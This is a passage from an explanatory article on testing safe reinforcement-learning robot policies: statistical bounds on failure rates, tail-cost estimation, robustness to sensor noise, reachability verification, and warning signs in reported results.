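Most of the main results rest on three training runs. At least one method controlled the tail on every running task, but none did on any navigation task. The two kinds of task differ in many ways besides how often safe, rewarding episodes occur, including how costs arise, and any of these differences could explain the result. Separating these explanations would require a navigation task whose tail is easy to control, or a running task whose tail is not.

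### How many test episodes are enough

A policy that fails in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 test episodes without a failure. Observing 100 episodes without a failure is therefore weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

To find out what a clean test does show, let p be the true failure rate. The chance of no failures in n independent episodes is (1−p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time satisfies

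(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean episodes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 100 clean episodes, this bound is 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean episodes, or about 4,700 episodes in total if one of them fails.

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this calculation to any number of failures. It is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing no more failures than were observed falls to the chosen threshold for ruling a rate out. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) also treats tests of robots trained by imitation as a series of passes and failures, and looks for the lower bound that underestimates the success rate by as little as possible.

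*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to policies that a buyer can run but not inspect. An episode fails if the robot doesn't complete its task or if its cost exceeds a budget, so a robot can't pass by standing still. The researchers tested four algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 10,000 episodes for each policy, and passed a policy only if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%. Two of the twelve policies passed. One simulated car failed in 4.6% of episodes but did not pass because its upper bound was 5.1%.

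Estimating the size of the tail takes more data than counting failures. On route C, a test of 100 trips gives a CVaR_0.1 estimate of twice the number of bad trips, as long as there are no more than ten. The estimate averages about 10, which is the true value, but its standard deviation is 4.4. The test has a 4% chance of including at most one bad trip, which would make route C appear to meet the manager's limit of 2. A rarer and worse event is easier to miss. If one episode in 1,000 has a cost of 1,000, it adds 10 to CVaR_0.1, but a test of 100 episodes has a 90% chance of not including it.

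Even the mean is uncertain if the tester assumes nothing about the distribution except its range. GS and colleagues make only this assumption when they bound the mean with Hoeffding's inequality. For the ant with TRPO-Lagrangian, the mean cost over 10,000 episodes was 29.7, but the guaranteed upper bound on the true mean was 44.7.

Running more test episodes gives a better estimate of how safe one trained policy is, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm would produce a safe policy if trained again. If one training run in five gives a dangerous policy, there is a 51% chance that three runs will all look fine. *CRAX* found that, on average, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% either side of the mean with two training runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three runs than with twenty, because the first three happened to give similar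 results. A company installing one frozen policy needs to test it over many episodes, while a researcher comparing algorithms also needs many training runs.

### What a clean test can miss

All these bounds assume that the policy is tested under the same conditions in which it will be used. GS and colleagues checked how much this matters by adding noise to the sensor readings, scaled to 5% of each reading's range. The ant's return fell from 2,863 to −45, and it failed its task in 91% of episodes. Its mean cost also fell, from 30 to 3, and no episode went over the cost budget, so someone who looked only at cost would have concluded that noise made the ant safer.

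Noise did more obvious harm on PointGoal1. The mean cost of the TRPO-Lagrangian policy rose only from 29 to 32, but the share of episodes with a cost above 100 rose from 2% to 11%. A simulated car was also unreliable when its commands took effect a few steps late, although it tolerated some random variation in its mass and friction. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides a test suite that applies repeatable disturbances to a robot's commands, measurements and inertia, so that different controllers can be tested under the same conditions.

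Running more test episodes cannot reveal a fault in the cost signal. After 10,000 trips along the edge of the unlisted loading dock, all with a recorded cost of zero, the formula gives a failure rate below 0.03%. That figure is correct for the cost the designer wrote down, which omits the dock. The designer can catch such errors only with evidence from outside the cost signal, for example by having people watch a sample of trips or comparing recorded costs with damage reports.

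The tested policy may also differ from the one in use. Many algorithms train a policy that chooses actions at random around a mean, but testers often run only the mean action, as Tetteh and Fleming did. This can make a policy look safer than it is. For example, a robot might aim for a line half a metre outside the yard, with a random sideways deviation whose standard deviation is also half a metre. The mean action keeps it out of the yard on every step, but the random deviation puts it inside on 16% of steps. Testing a deterministic version can also make a policy look more dangerous than it is. A deterministic version of the robot that tosses a coin between routes A and C might always take C, at twice the permitted mean cost. The policy should choose its actions in the test exactly as it will on the site.

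### Checking the network itself

Running episodes tests a policy only on the sensor readings that happen to occur. Reachability analysis calculates a range that contains every action the network could choose if its readings were slightly wrong. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a small wheeled robot navigating among obstacles. The paper's method, VIA, trains the robot with a limit on the worst tenth of episodes and then checks the finished network.

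The check used by He and colleagues starts from a state that the robot visited and allows each input to be off by up to ε = 0.01. It represents the possible inputs by a polynomial and passes this through the network layer by layer, along with an interval large enough to cover any approximation error. This gives a guaranteed range for the robot's speed and turning rate. The check then takes the lowest, middle and highest value of each and simulates the robot's motion under all nine combinations until its next decision. If none leads to a collision, the state counts as safe. The safety rate is the share of visited states that pass.

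The proof covers only the range of actions. The nine simulated motions are a sample from that range, and each covers only one decision, so a car that can no longer stop in time still passes the check if the collision would happen later. He et al. state that the check is not a formal proof that the robot will stay safe as it moves.

| Method | Collisions | Average cost | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
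| TD3, no cost limit | 15.0% | – | 98.4% |
| RCPO, limit on expected cost | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| VIA, limit on the worst tenth | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

VIA had a higher average cost than RCPO but a better safety rate, from which He and colleagues conclude that reachability analysis can reveal risks that average cost does not. The first row gives reason for caution, because TD3 has a higher safety rate than RCPO even though it collided almost four times as often. A collision involves only a few of the states in an episode, so it hardly affects a rate calculated over all of them.

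The same thing happened on a real robot. Over 500 trials, collisions rose from 1.7% in simulation to 8.0%, while the safety rate stayed at about 99%. The check is therefore best used to find states where a small sensor error could cause a crash, so that engineers can examine them. It took 2.5 seconds per state. The error intervals grow with the size of the network, so the researchers kept the hidden layers to 26 units, whereas the networks that Tetteh and Fleming trained had 256 in each layer.

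### Warning signs in reported results

- The report gives low costs but no returns, or returns close to those of a robot that stands still.

- There is no comparison with an agent trained without a limit. On two of the easiest-level CRAX tasks, ordinary PPO stayed within budget while ignoring costs, so meeting the budget there says nothing about a safety method.

- The test budget is looser than the training budget. GS and colleagues trained with a limit of 25 and tested with 100. For their best ant policy under small adversarial disturbances, the upper bound on the failure rate averaged 3% at a budget of 100 and 80% at a budget of 25.

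- Averages over training runs hide a bad one. OQ-SAC's CVaR_0.1 on the walker averaged 10.7, well within the budget of 25, but one of the five policies was at 28.3.

- The report says "no violations" without giving the number of episodes. Dividing 3 by that number shows how high the failure rate could still be.

- The researchers picked the best of many saved policies using the same episodes that they report. If they test 20 copies of route C on 20 trips each, at least one copy is almost certain to have no bad trips.

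- Episodes have different lengths. A robot that falls over early has less time to incur costs, so the report should also give episode lengths and the cost per step.

- A rival algorithm does unusually badly. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of CPO on PointGoal1 and found mean costs of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.1 times the limit. The returns were 78%, 81% and 28% of ordinary PPO's, so a poor result may come from the code and not the method.

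- The agent learned on a real machine, but the report gives costs only for the finished policy.
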